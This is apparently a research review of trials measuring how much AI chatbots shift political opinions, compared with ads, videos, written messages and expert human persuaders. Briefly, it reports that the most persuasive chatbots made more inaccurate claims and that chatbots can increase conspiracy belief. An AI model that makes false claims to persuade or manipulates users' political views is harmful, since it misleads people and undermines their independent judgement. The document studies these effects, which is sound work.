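| Immigration policy; a strong human video in a survey, immediate answer | About 9 points | Doubting that a similar effect is peculiar to chatbots | Expecting 9 points from an average message or on every issue |
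| Attitudes to immigrants or transgender people; conversations with stories, answers days to months later | 0.08 to 0.22 standard deviations, roughly 2 to 6 points | Judging how much of a chatbot's effect on such attitudes lasts | Judging immediate effects, or effects on candidates |
| Attitudes to immigrants; doorstep arguments without stories, answers days to months later | 0.03 standard deviations, under 1 point and indistinguishable from zero | Doubting that two-way argument is enough by itself | Concluding that a chatbot's arguments have no immediate effect |

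## How far chatbot conversations move opinions

Randomised trials of persuasive chatbots have found average effects on political opinion of about 1 to 14 points on a 0–100 scale. The effects are smallest for well-known presidential candidates and largest for policy questions, as in earlier persuasion experiments.

### An early result on conspiracy theories

Expectations for chatbots rose after *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The study tested belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had regarded as almost immune to argument, rather than ordinary political opinions. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then argued against that theory over three rounds of messages, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory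 fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

The 20% is a share of the starting level, so a 20% fall from 80 out of 100 is 16 points. A change that large would be hard to achieve in a policy trial, because many participants already agree with the chatbot and have little room to move, whereas everyone in the conspiracy trial started as a believer. A conspiracy theory is also a claim about facts, so a chatbot can answer the specific evidence a believer offers. Opinions on the minimum wage depend partly on values, which evidence can't settle.

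Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that chatbot conversations correcting conspiracy beliefs persuade people about equally well whether they think they are talking to an AI or to a human, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracies.

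### 707 issues and 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* is the largest test of ordinary political opinion. In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns and rated it again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

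The average effect was 9.4 points. The models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Their instructions also varied, so the average depends on the mix of models and instructions that the researchers chose to test. For the leading commercial models, the effect was about 10.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a persuader combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information could move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially opposed the position. They used part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect. Using the same data for both steps would have exaggerated the effect, because the combinations that score highest do so partly by chance.

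The July 2025 preprint and the version accepted by Science report identical effects for model size, training, instructions and personalisation, though a few secondary estimates differ in the second decimal place. The abstract changed more, since the preprint described the modest role of model size and personalisation as contrary to popular concerns, while the accepted version says only that they had smaller effects.

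### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four trials, including one with chatbots for Harris and Trump. The 2,306 participants in that trial placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that used these answers to argue for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. In 2025 the researchers ran similar trials before the Canadian federal election, with 1,530 people, and the Polish presidential election, with 2,118.

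None of the three election trials had a control group. Each compared people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. If one chatbot moves opinion *a* points towards its candidate and the other moves it *b* points the opposite way, the two groups end up *a* + *b* points apart. The average effect of a single chatbot is then half the gap:

| Election | Gap between the two chatbots (95% interval) | Average effect of one chatbot |
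|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 points (1.0 to 1.9) |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 points (3.8 to 6.3) |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 points (3.3 to 6.6) |

Changes from participants' first to final answers are less reliable than a comparison between groups, but they are consistent with the halved figures. In Canada, the chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, both chatbots moved opinion 5.2 points towards their candidates.

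Commentary on the trials has blurred the distinction between the average effect of one chatbot and the gap between the chatbots. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that conversations favouring an American candidate increased support for that candidate by around 2 to 3 points. That range fits the gap between the chatbots, while the average effect of one chatbot was about half as large.

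The fourth trial, with 501 people, concerned a 2024 proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Only people with strong views had a control group. Among strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7), a rough estimate because the group had only 99 people. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Everyone in between talked to a chatbot arguing for one side or the other, and the gap of 22.7 points between those two groups implies an average effect of about 11 points.

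Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, and in Poland the effect depended heavily on which candidates they could choose from. The chatbot for Karol Nawrocki raised his share of intended first-round votes by 6.3 percentage points compared with the chatbot for his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. When the same participants chose between only these two, as they would in a runoff, the difference was 13.3 points. The first round had other candidates, so someone who turned away from Trzaskowski could choose one of them instead of Nawrocki.

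### What raises or lowers the effect

How far opinions move depends most on the topic. Similar conversations produced a gap between people who talked to different chatbots that was about three and a half times as large among Canadians and Poles as among Americans, whose opinions of the candidates were more settled. In the United States, participants' first answers and the chatbot they talked to account for 94% of the variation in final answers, compared with about 79% in the other two countries. Among Americans, the gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 1.9 in conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

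Model size matters less. Researchers measure it by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. Across all the models in the British experiments, ten times more compute went with an effect 1.6 points larger (1.1 to 2.1). The relationship is logarithmic, so a hundred times more compute would add about 3.2 points. The comparison is cleaner among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same later training, where the gain was 1.8 points per tenfold increase. The largest of these models had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, which corresponds to a gain of almost 7 points.

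Among commercial models, which companies had trained further in their own ways, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in size was only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

Such reversals probably come from later training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points. The March 2025 version, which is about the same size, was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, a larger gain than the estimate for a hundredfold increase in compute. Training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points to freely available models but only 0.6 to commercial ones. The abstract's figure of 51% for the gain from later training appears to be the relative increase for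 a small model whose effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, a gain of about 3 points.

The number of factual claims also predicts the effect, though researchers disagree about how much it matters. In the British experiments, instructions to emphasise facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a plain instruction to persuade. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. When Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use facts, the gap between rival chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

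*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* raises an objection to that test: a model forbidden to use facts could become worse at conversation in general. Its two trials used the same fact-based instructions as the British experiments and found no overall benefit. In the first, the shift in support for in-state tuition was 19.6 percentage points with those instructions and 21.0 with plain ones. The effect depended on the model. In the second trial, the instructions reduced GPT-5's shift from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive with them.

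Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited some chatbots to the length and speed of human messages. The average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, so extra claims probably add less when a conversation already contains many. The restriction also changed the length and pace of the messages, so the claims may not explain the whole difference. Together, these experiments make it likely that information contributes to persuasion, but a count of claims can't predict how persuasive a new model will be.

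Personalisation had the smallest effect of these factors. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some conditions also details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Smaller trials could easily miss a gain of that size. In Poland, chatbots without personal information were not detectably less persuasive, but the interval for the difference is about 9 points wide. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded people more than a single generic one, in experiments where AI moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points.

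### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. Across the British experiments, an automated check rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. In the combinations that yielded the 15.9-point estimate, chatbots made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one overall.

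The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use made-up information also did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

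### Trials with newer models

Trials from 2026 with newer models found some larger effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for ten British policies. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral subject, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.9 points, 4.5 points more than the 2025 average.

The newer models may not account for all of that increase. Elite debaters had chosen the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively. All the chatbots had the fact-based instructions, for which the 2025 average was 10.6 points. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Because the policies, models and conversation lengths all differed, we can't tell how much of the remaining 3 points comes from the models.

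In the trial on disclosure, GPT-5.6 raised support for policies by 12.6 points. This figure measures the change from participants' first answer to their last, because the trial had no control group without persuasion. The trial also used 60 issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in 2025. Support rose only 6.3 points among participants who learned beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them and saw its instructions. Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference.

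The trials in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* repeated two questions from the earlier Yale research, so newer models can be compared with an older one. Four models from 2025 raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points and the share opposing a $15 minimum wage by 13.6. Chen and colleagues had measured shifts of 20.3 and 12.5 points with Claude 3.5. The absolute effects on these questions hardly changed, although the paper attributes a substantial increase in persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability. Models of the same generation differed more, with average shifts in the second trial ranging from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

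The petition experiments show how much the chatbot's task matters. When models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to obtain signatures, support for the petitions rose by only about 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the increase ranged from roughly half a point to 7 points, depending on the persuasion strategy.

### Chatbot effects beside their baselines

The table pairs each main result with the closest baseline available from earlier experiments.

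| Outcome | Chatbot effect | Closest baseline | Does the effect exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between Harris and Trump | 1.4 points | 0.7 to 1.2 points, from presidential advertisements in surveys | Slightly, if at all |
| Preference between candidates in Canada and Poland | About 5 points | 1.2 to 2.3 points, from advertisements for mostly lesser-known American candidates | Probably, but the baseline comes from another country |
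| British policy issues, average of the 2025 conditions | 9.4 points | About 9 points, from a strong human video on immigration | No |
| Ten British policies, newer models | 13.9 points | The same video | Yes, on policies selected as easy to argue |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without strong views | About 11 points | 3.2 percentage points, from campaigns in ordinary life | Unclear, because the baseline measures votes cast after a campaign |
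| Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% of the initial belief | None among the earlier political experiments | Unclear |

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and they judge that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". For the American election, they compare chatbots' effect on survey answers with advertising's effect on votes, and they count the gap between two opposing chatbots as the effect of one. Correcting both problems leaves an effect of 1.4 points for a chatbot and about 1 point for advertising. Even this comparison is approximate, because the chatbot trial used a single scale running from one candidate to the other, while the advertising experiments asked about each candidate separately.

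The policy results look much larger than advertising effects mainly because of their topic. An effect of 9.4 points is about eight times that of a presidential advertisement, but the video on immigration was about as persuasive as the chatbot. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in Science on the British and election trials, calls AI effectively "although not extraordinarily" persuasive, which fits these comparisons better.

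The results from Canada and Poland are harder to explain by topic or scale. Both concern candidates for national office and were measured on the same kind of 0–100 preference scale as in the American trial. Even the lower ends of their intervals, 3.8 and 3.3 points, are above the range for lesser-known American candidates. Differences between the electorates could still explain part of the gap, since nobody tested advertisements on the same Canadians and Poles. The 13.9-point effect on British policies also exceeds the baseline, but that baseline comes from a single video about a different issue in a different country. The 2025 British experiments offer a closer comparison, since written messages from two of the same models moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, about 3 points less than conversations with those models did.

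## Chatbots compared with advertisements, human persuaders and written messages

A baseline comes from other trials, which had different participants, asked different questions and ran in different years. Any of these differences can make a chatbot look strong or weak. Testing the chatbot against a comparator in the same trial removes these differences.

It also gives a more precise answer. In the first Yale experiment, the chatbot's effect of 0.363 on the 1–5 scale had a standard error of 0.027, and the video's effect of 0.349 had one of 0.031. If these figures came from two separate trials, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.027² + 0.031²) = 0.041. But both effects subtract the mean of the same control group, which therefore cancels:

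(chatbot − control) − (video − control) = chatbot − video.

The chance error in the control group's mean cancels too. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.601, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally persuasive. This p-value implies a standard error of about 0.027 for the difference, a third smaller than 0.041. Two separate trials would need more than twice as many participants to reach the same standard error.

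### "Four times as persuasive as an advertisement"

The best-known comparison between chatbots and advertising uses numbers from separate trials, because the chatbot trial didn't show anyone an advertisement. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, four times the impact of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters* and *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, give the same ratio.

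The figure of about 1 point for advertisements is reasonable because it fits the survey experiments from those two presidential races. The figure for chatbots is harder to defend because it describes one chatbot and the group that moved furthest. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points, about twice the effect of an advertisement. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, also presented both chatbot figures to Science in Poland as results of conversations about policy, the more persuasive kind.

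The advertising average includes supporters and opponents, and good and bad advertisements. The comparable chatbot figure is the average effect on all participants, 1.4 points, which makes the ratio about 1.4 instead of 4.

A campaign might care mainly about persuading opponents, since its supporters have little room to move. The relevant baseline would then be the effect of advertisements for Harris on likely Trump voters. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had similarly small effects on different kinds of viewer, so this effect is probably also near 1 point. A ratio of three or four is therefore plausible for that group, but it doesn't apply to chatbots in general. Because the trial had no control group, it also can't separate the effect of the chatbot for Harris from that of the chatbot for Trump.

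The conversations lasted about six minutes, while most campaign advertisements run for 30 or 60 seconds. Advertisements have a larger effect per minute of attention, at about 1 point in a minute or less compared with 1.4 points in six minutes. But this calculation overstates advertising's advantage, because the effects of repeated advertisements don't simply add up. Six weeks of advertisements on Facebook had little or no effect on opinions of Trump.

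The advertisements also come from earlier elections. Voters knew Trump better in 2024 than in 2016, so an advertisement tested in 2024 might have had less effect, which would raise the ratio. The difference in rating scales could raise or lower it. A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Dividing 3.9 by Coppock and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 points for vote intention gives 5.6, while dividing it by their 1.2 points for candidate ratings gives 3.3. The difference between the two effects is easier to interpret than their ratio. On average, the chatbots moved preferences roughly half a point more than an advertisement.

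### Videos and advertisements in the same trial

Three experiments by overlapping teams tested chatbots directly against videos of human persuaders. All three recruited Americans through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. The word counts are medians per conversation.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Words the chatbot wrote | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Yale experiment, immigration | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 258 | Three-minute video of a teacher | 0.363 for the chatbot, 0.349 for the video, on a 1–5 scale |
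| Second Yale experiment, three issues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 281 | Campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds | Equal shares of supporters; advertisements ahead by 0.059 on the 1–5 scale |
| August 2025, immigration | Four models from 2025 | 614 | Video of 30 to 60 seconds | Support up 20.3 percentage points with the chatbots, 13.5 with the video |

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned 5,198 participants to the teacher's video, an unrelated video, or a chatbot that presented itself as either an AI or a human. The outcome was the average of three questions about in-state tuition, government help with college costs and equal access to government benefits. The two versions of the chatbot did equally well, so the researchers combined them. On a 0–100 scale, the chatbot's advantage over the teacher's video was 0.4 points, with an interval from about −1 to 1.7, which rules out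 a large advantage for either. The two were still about equal five weeks later.

The teacher's video was long and had already proved effective, so Chen and colleagues used ordinary campaign advertisements in the second experiment. It had 5,267 participants and covered tuition, restroom access and the minimum wage. The advertisements' lead of 0.059 equals 1.5 points out of 100 (0.3 to 2.7). The interval for the difference in the share of supporters runs from about −2 to 2 percentage points. An advertisement of a minute or less did at least as well as a conversation in which the chatbot typically sent five messages.

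*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, reports that in August 2025 the chatbots outperformed the immigration video by 6.8 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. Each of the four models outperformed the video, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

This lead rests on one video about one issue. The trial was meant to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but participants assigned to it saw a blank page because of a technical fault. Chen, Kalla and Le moved them into the control group and instead used the advertisement's effect from the second Yale experiment, a very similar trial, reweighted to fit the new participants. Their follow-up in November 2025, which tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no advertisement.

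One video is a small sample of the advertisements campaigns can produce. If advertisements on policy vary as much as the candidate advertisements in Swayable's archive, and this one was typical, an advertisement one standard deviation better would have raised support by about 20 points, matching the chatbots.

### Do newer models explain the change?

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign advertisements. But the length of the conversations and the chatbots' instructions also changed between experiments. The chatbots in August 2025 wrote more than twice as much as those in the second Yale experiment, while participants typed a median of 68 words instead of 89. The Yale chatbots were told to follow advice from canvassing and write at an eighth-grade reading level. The later chatbots were told either simply to persuade or to concentrate on facts and evidence.

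The chatbots shifted support for in-state tuition by the same amount in both experiments, so their own results don't show an improvement either. If the chatbots were no more persuasive, their advantage came from being compared with a weaker video.

The published figures support this reading. Across the three issues in the second Yale experiment, advertisements and chatbots won the same share of supporters. But on the minimum wage the advertisement gained only 9.7 points and the chatbot 12.5, so the advertisements must have done better than the chatbots on at least one of the other issues. If the three issues counted equally and the tuition advertisement gained only 13.5 points, as the video did in August, the restroom advertisement would have needed to gain about 16 points for the averages to match. The chatbot on that issue gained 6. More likely, the tuition advertisement did better in the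 earlier experiment than the video did in August. The later video may have been less persuasive, or its audience harder to persuade.

The longer messages might still have helped, since newer models lost 4.2 points when they had to match the length and speed of human messages. But the amount of text doubled between the second Yale experiment and the August trial with no visible gain on tuition, perhaps because the models used fewer words more effectively under the earlier instructions. A trial to isolate the models' contribution would have to run an old and a new model side by side, with the same instructions, word limit and comparison advertisement.

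### Conversation or a written message

A campaign can send everyone a single message written by an AI model, which is simpler than using a chatbot and demands less of the audience. Whether conversation is worth the extra effort depends on how much more persuasive it is than the written message.

In the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was more persuasive than 200-word written messages. The difference was 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

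Lisa Argyle and colleagues found no such gain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change. Control participants read or chatted about board games.

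Argyle and colleagues found that direct argument in conversation was about as persuasive as a message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest method and had no detectable effect on opinions about immigration. They had predicted that both kinds of conversation would be more persuasive than both kinds of message.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The effects in the American experiments were only 2.5 to 4 points, so a 41% gain, like the one in the British study, would have been 1.0 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues calculated that their experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They could therefore easily have missed a 41% gain, but would probably have detected a gain of 3 points. The results are incompatible only if conversation adds a fixed number of points, and neither study implies that it does.

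The amount of information is another likely reason. When Argyle and colleagues summarised GPT-4's arguments, they found much the same core arguments in the messages and the conversations, so their experiments come close to testing interaction by itself. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more facts than a 200-word message. If people are persuaded largely by facts, a conversation should be more persuasive than a message when it supplies more facts, and otherwise about as persuasive. The weak results of motivational interviewing fit this explanation, because GPT-4 was instructed not to introduce new arguments. So does the British finding that instructions to provide facts worked better than instructions to draw out people's views or tell stories.

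This explanation is more convincing than one based on the difference in models, but neither study tests it directly. A better test would compare a conversation with a written message of the same length that made the same claims. If the conversation were still 3 points more persuasive, the advantage would come from the back-and-forth. Longer or repeated conversations might have different effects from the short ones in the American experiments, as Argyle and colleagues acknowledge.

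Comparing numbers from separate trials would wrongly make conversations with AI look no more persuasive than written messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, written messages from AI moved views on policies by 9.7 points, slightly more than the British average of 9.4 points for conversations. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 9.7 points are the change from before the message to after it, without subtracting a control group's change, and the policies were different.

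### Chatbots against people

How a chatbot compares with human persuaders depends heavily on who the people are, what they stand to gain and how they have to communicate. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 participants to short online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and politics.

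Participants were more likely to end up agreeing more with their opponent when it was GPT-4 with their personal details than when it was a human without them, with odds 81% higher (interval 26% to 161%). The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time comes from this result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. That figure leaves out ties, when both opponents would have been equally persuasive, and it is not the share of people who changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 on a 1–5 scale, or 9 points out of 100 (interval 3 to 15).

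Without personal details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human opponent's, but the interval runs from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 could have a clear advantage or people a small one. The large benefit from personal details also warrants caution, because the British experiments, with a far larger sample, found that personalisation added only 0.4 points on average.

The debate format makes the result hard to compare with other trials. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had to argue, which may be because arguing for it persuaded them. The experiment had no group without a debate, so it shows which opponent did better but not how far either one moved opinion. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

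The human debaters had no financial reason to win. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for successful persuasion in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

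When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the correct answer and 10.3 for the wrong one. People followed correct advice from either source more than 85% of the time, which left little room for a difference. These percentages are not persuasion effects, because many people would have chosen the same answers alone. Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. The results are weak evidence about political persuasion, because people were choosing between two answers, often to a trivia question, on which most people have no settled opinion to defend.

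### What an average of zero means

AI was more persuasive than people in these two experiments, at least in some conditions, and about equally persuasive in the Yale experiments. All of them are included in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, whose search ended on 22 May 2025. The average difference in the meta-analysis was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 27, that is an advantage for AI of about half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of people to 2.5 points in favour of AI.

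The interval describes the average across studies, and the studies disagree. Hölbling and colleagues measure the disagreement with I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the true differences between studies, and σ² is the typical variance due to sampling error. Their I² is 76%, so about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. If the 12 estimates counted about equally, τ would be roughly 0.11. The true difference in a new study could then plausibly range from 5 points in favour of people to 6 points in favour of AI. With this much variation, the average of zero is a poor prediction for any particular chatbot and human opponent.

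Some of the variation probably comes from combining different kinds of studies. Seven of the 12 estimates concern single messages, and five come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The outcomes include policy opinions, quiz answers and readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the differences, and none did by itself. A combined analysis appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated six coefficients from 12 results. It also implied that the GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests it was fitting noise. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

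An earlier meta-analysis, published by Huang and Wang in 2023, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that it found no difference between AI and people in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was less effective at changing intentions. The meta-analysis is too early to include evidence on current chatbots.

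### Expert persuaders

The strongest test so far came after both meta-analyses. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trial on ten British policies also compared the newer models with several kinds of human persuader, all in typed conversation. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a tournament that began with 1,154 people, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters spent about eight paid hours researching the policies they had chosen. The best performers in the expert groups and among the tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

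| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a control group | AI's advantage over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |

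AI's advantage over ordinary online workers was nearly twice its advantage over debaters, so trials that compare chatbots with untrained people make chatbots look better. But no group of people matched the AI, and none of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies did so reliably. In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

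The coached debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was held to similar lengths and delays, the difference between them was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), so its advantage in the main test depended on how much it could write. The AI still led by 6.0 points when compared with conversations in which the human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening rather than facts.

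The chat software may have added to that advantage by preventing people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could use prepared answers. A debater who needs 95 seconds for 54 words communicates at about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of the speed of ordinary speech. The trial shows that AI is the better persuader in live typed conversation, but not whether it would be more persuasive than the same people on a doorstep or over the phone.

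## How party and prior opinion change the estimate

An average treatment effect combines people who already agreed with the chatbot's position and people who disagreed with it. These groups often move by different amounts, so the same chatbot can have a large average effect in one sample and a modest one in another. Party and prior opinion overlap but differ. Most Democrats support a $15 minimum wage, for example, but a chatbot arguing for it may still be talking to a Democrat who opposes it.

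This report uses "partisan moderation" in the statistical sense, meaning that an effect is larger among one party's supporters than another's. It does not mean that people's views move towards the middle, as "moderation" does in everyday language.

On a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), suppose a chatbot for Harris moves a Trump voter from 90 to 85 and a Harris voter from 10 to 9. There is partisan moderation because the Trump voter moved further. Only the Trump voter's view became more moderate, since the Harris voter moved towards the extreme. If another chatbot moves both voters three points towards 50, both views become more moderate, but there is no partisan moderation.

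### Do partisans resist opposing arguments?

Many researchers expected persuasion to fail with people who already held the opposing view. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to be right but also to reach the conclusion they prefer. When the second motive dominates, they interpret new information to suit their existing view. The strongest version of the theory predicts backlash, in which an argument against someone's view makes them hold it more firmly. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described such a reaction in 1956 among cult members whose predicted doomsday had not arrived. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported a similar pattern in 1979 in a laboratory study of opinions on capital punishment, and Taber and Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006. If backlash were common, a chatbot arguing for Harris would push Trump voters further towards Trump, and an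 effect near zero could be the average of two large effects in opposite directions.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive, by small and similar amounts. An argument for immigration slightly raises support among both opponents and supporters, and an argument against immigration lowers support in both groups. On a graph of opinion before and after the argument, the two groups form parallel lines. The groups still disagree as much as before, but this isn't evidence that either side ignored the argument.

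Coppock's evidence comes from 23 survey experiments on topics such as gun control, free trade, drone strikes and the minimum wage. In one of them, participants read newspaper opinion articles, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved towards the articles' positions by similar amounts. Coppock and Andrew Guess also redesigned the 1979 study, which had relied on participants' own accounts of how their views had changed. When they measured opinions directly, the apparent backlash disappeared. The 2022 published version of Coppock's book describes backlash as "rare to nonexistent".

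The argument covers information about policies but not group cues, which tell people which party or group supports a position. Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), and several thought this exclusion important. John Sides pointed out that outside surveys, where most messages carry group cues, Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues. Andrew Little saw no contradiction with the argument, because supporters of different parties may encounter different information.

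Sides also asked whether persuasion still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. This matters politically because unequal movement can bring the parties closer together or drive them further apart. Diana Mutz noted that parties moving strictly in parallel never reach agreement, because the original gap remains.

Other critics questioned whether the absence of backlash disproves motivated reasoning. Little argued that partisan motives would usually weaken the effect of an argument without reversing it. Jamie Druckman added that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor manipulated them, so a milder form of motivated reasoning could still occur.

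The milder form is hard to detect because someone who discounts an argument because it is unwelcome can look just like someone who already has good evidence against it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a test based on the order of information. If people update their beliefs rationally, the same facts should lead to the same conclusion in any order. They therefore randomise which party's endorsement of a ballot proposition participants see, and when they see it. If an early endorsement leads to a different final opinion than a late one, it has probably changed how people processed the information in between.

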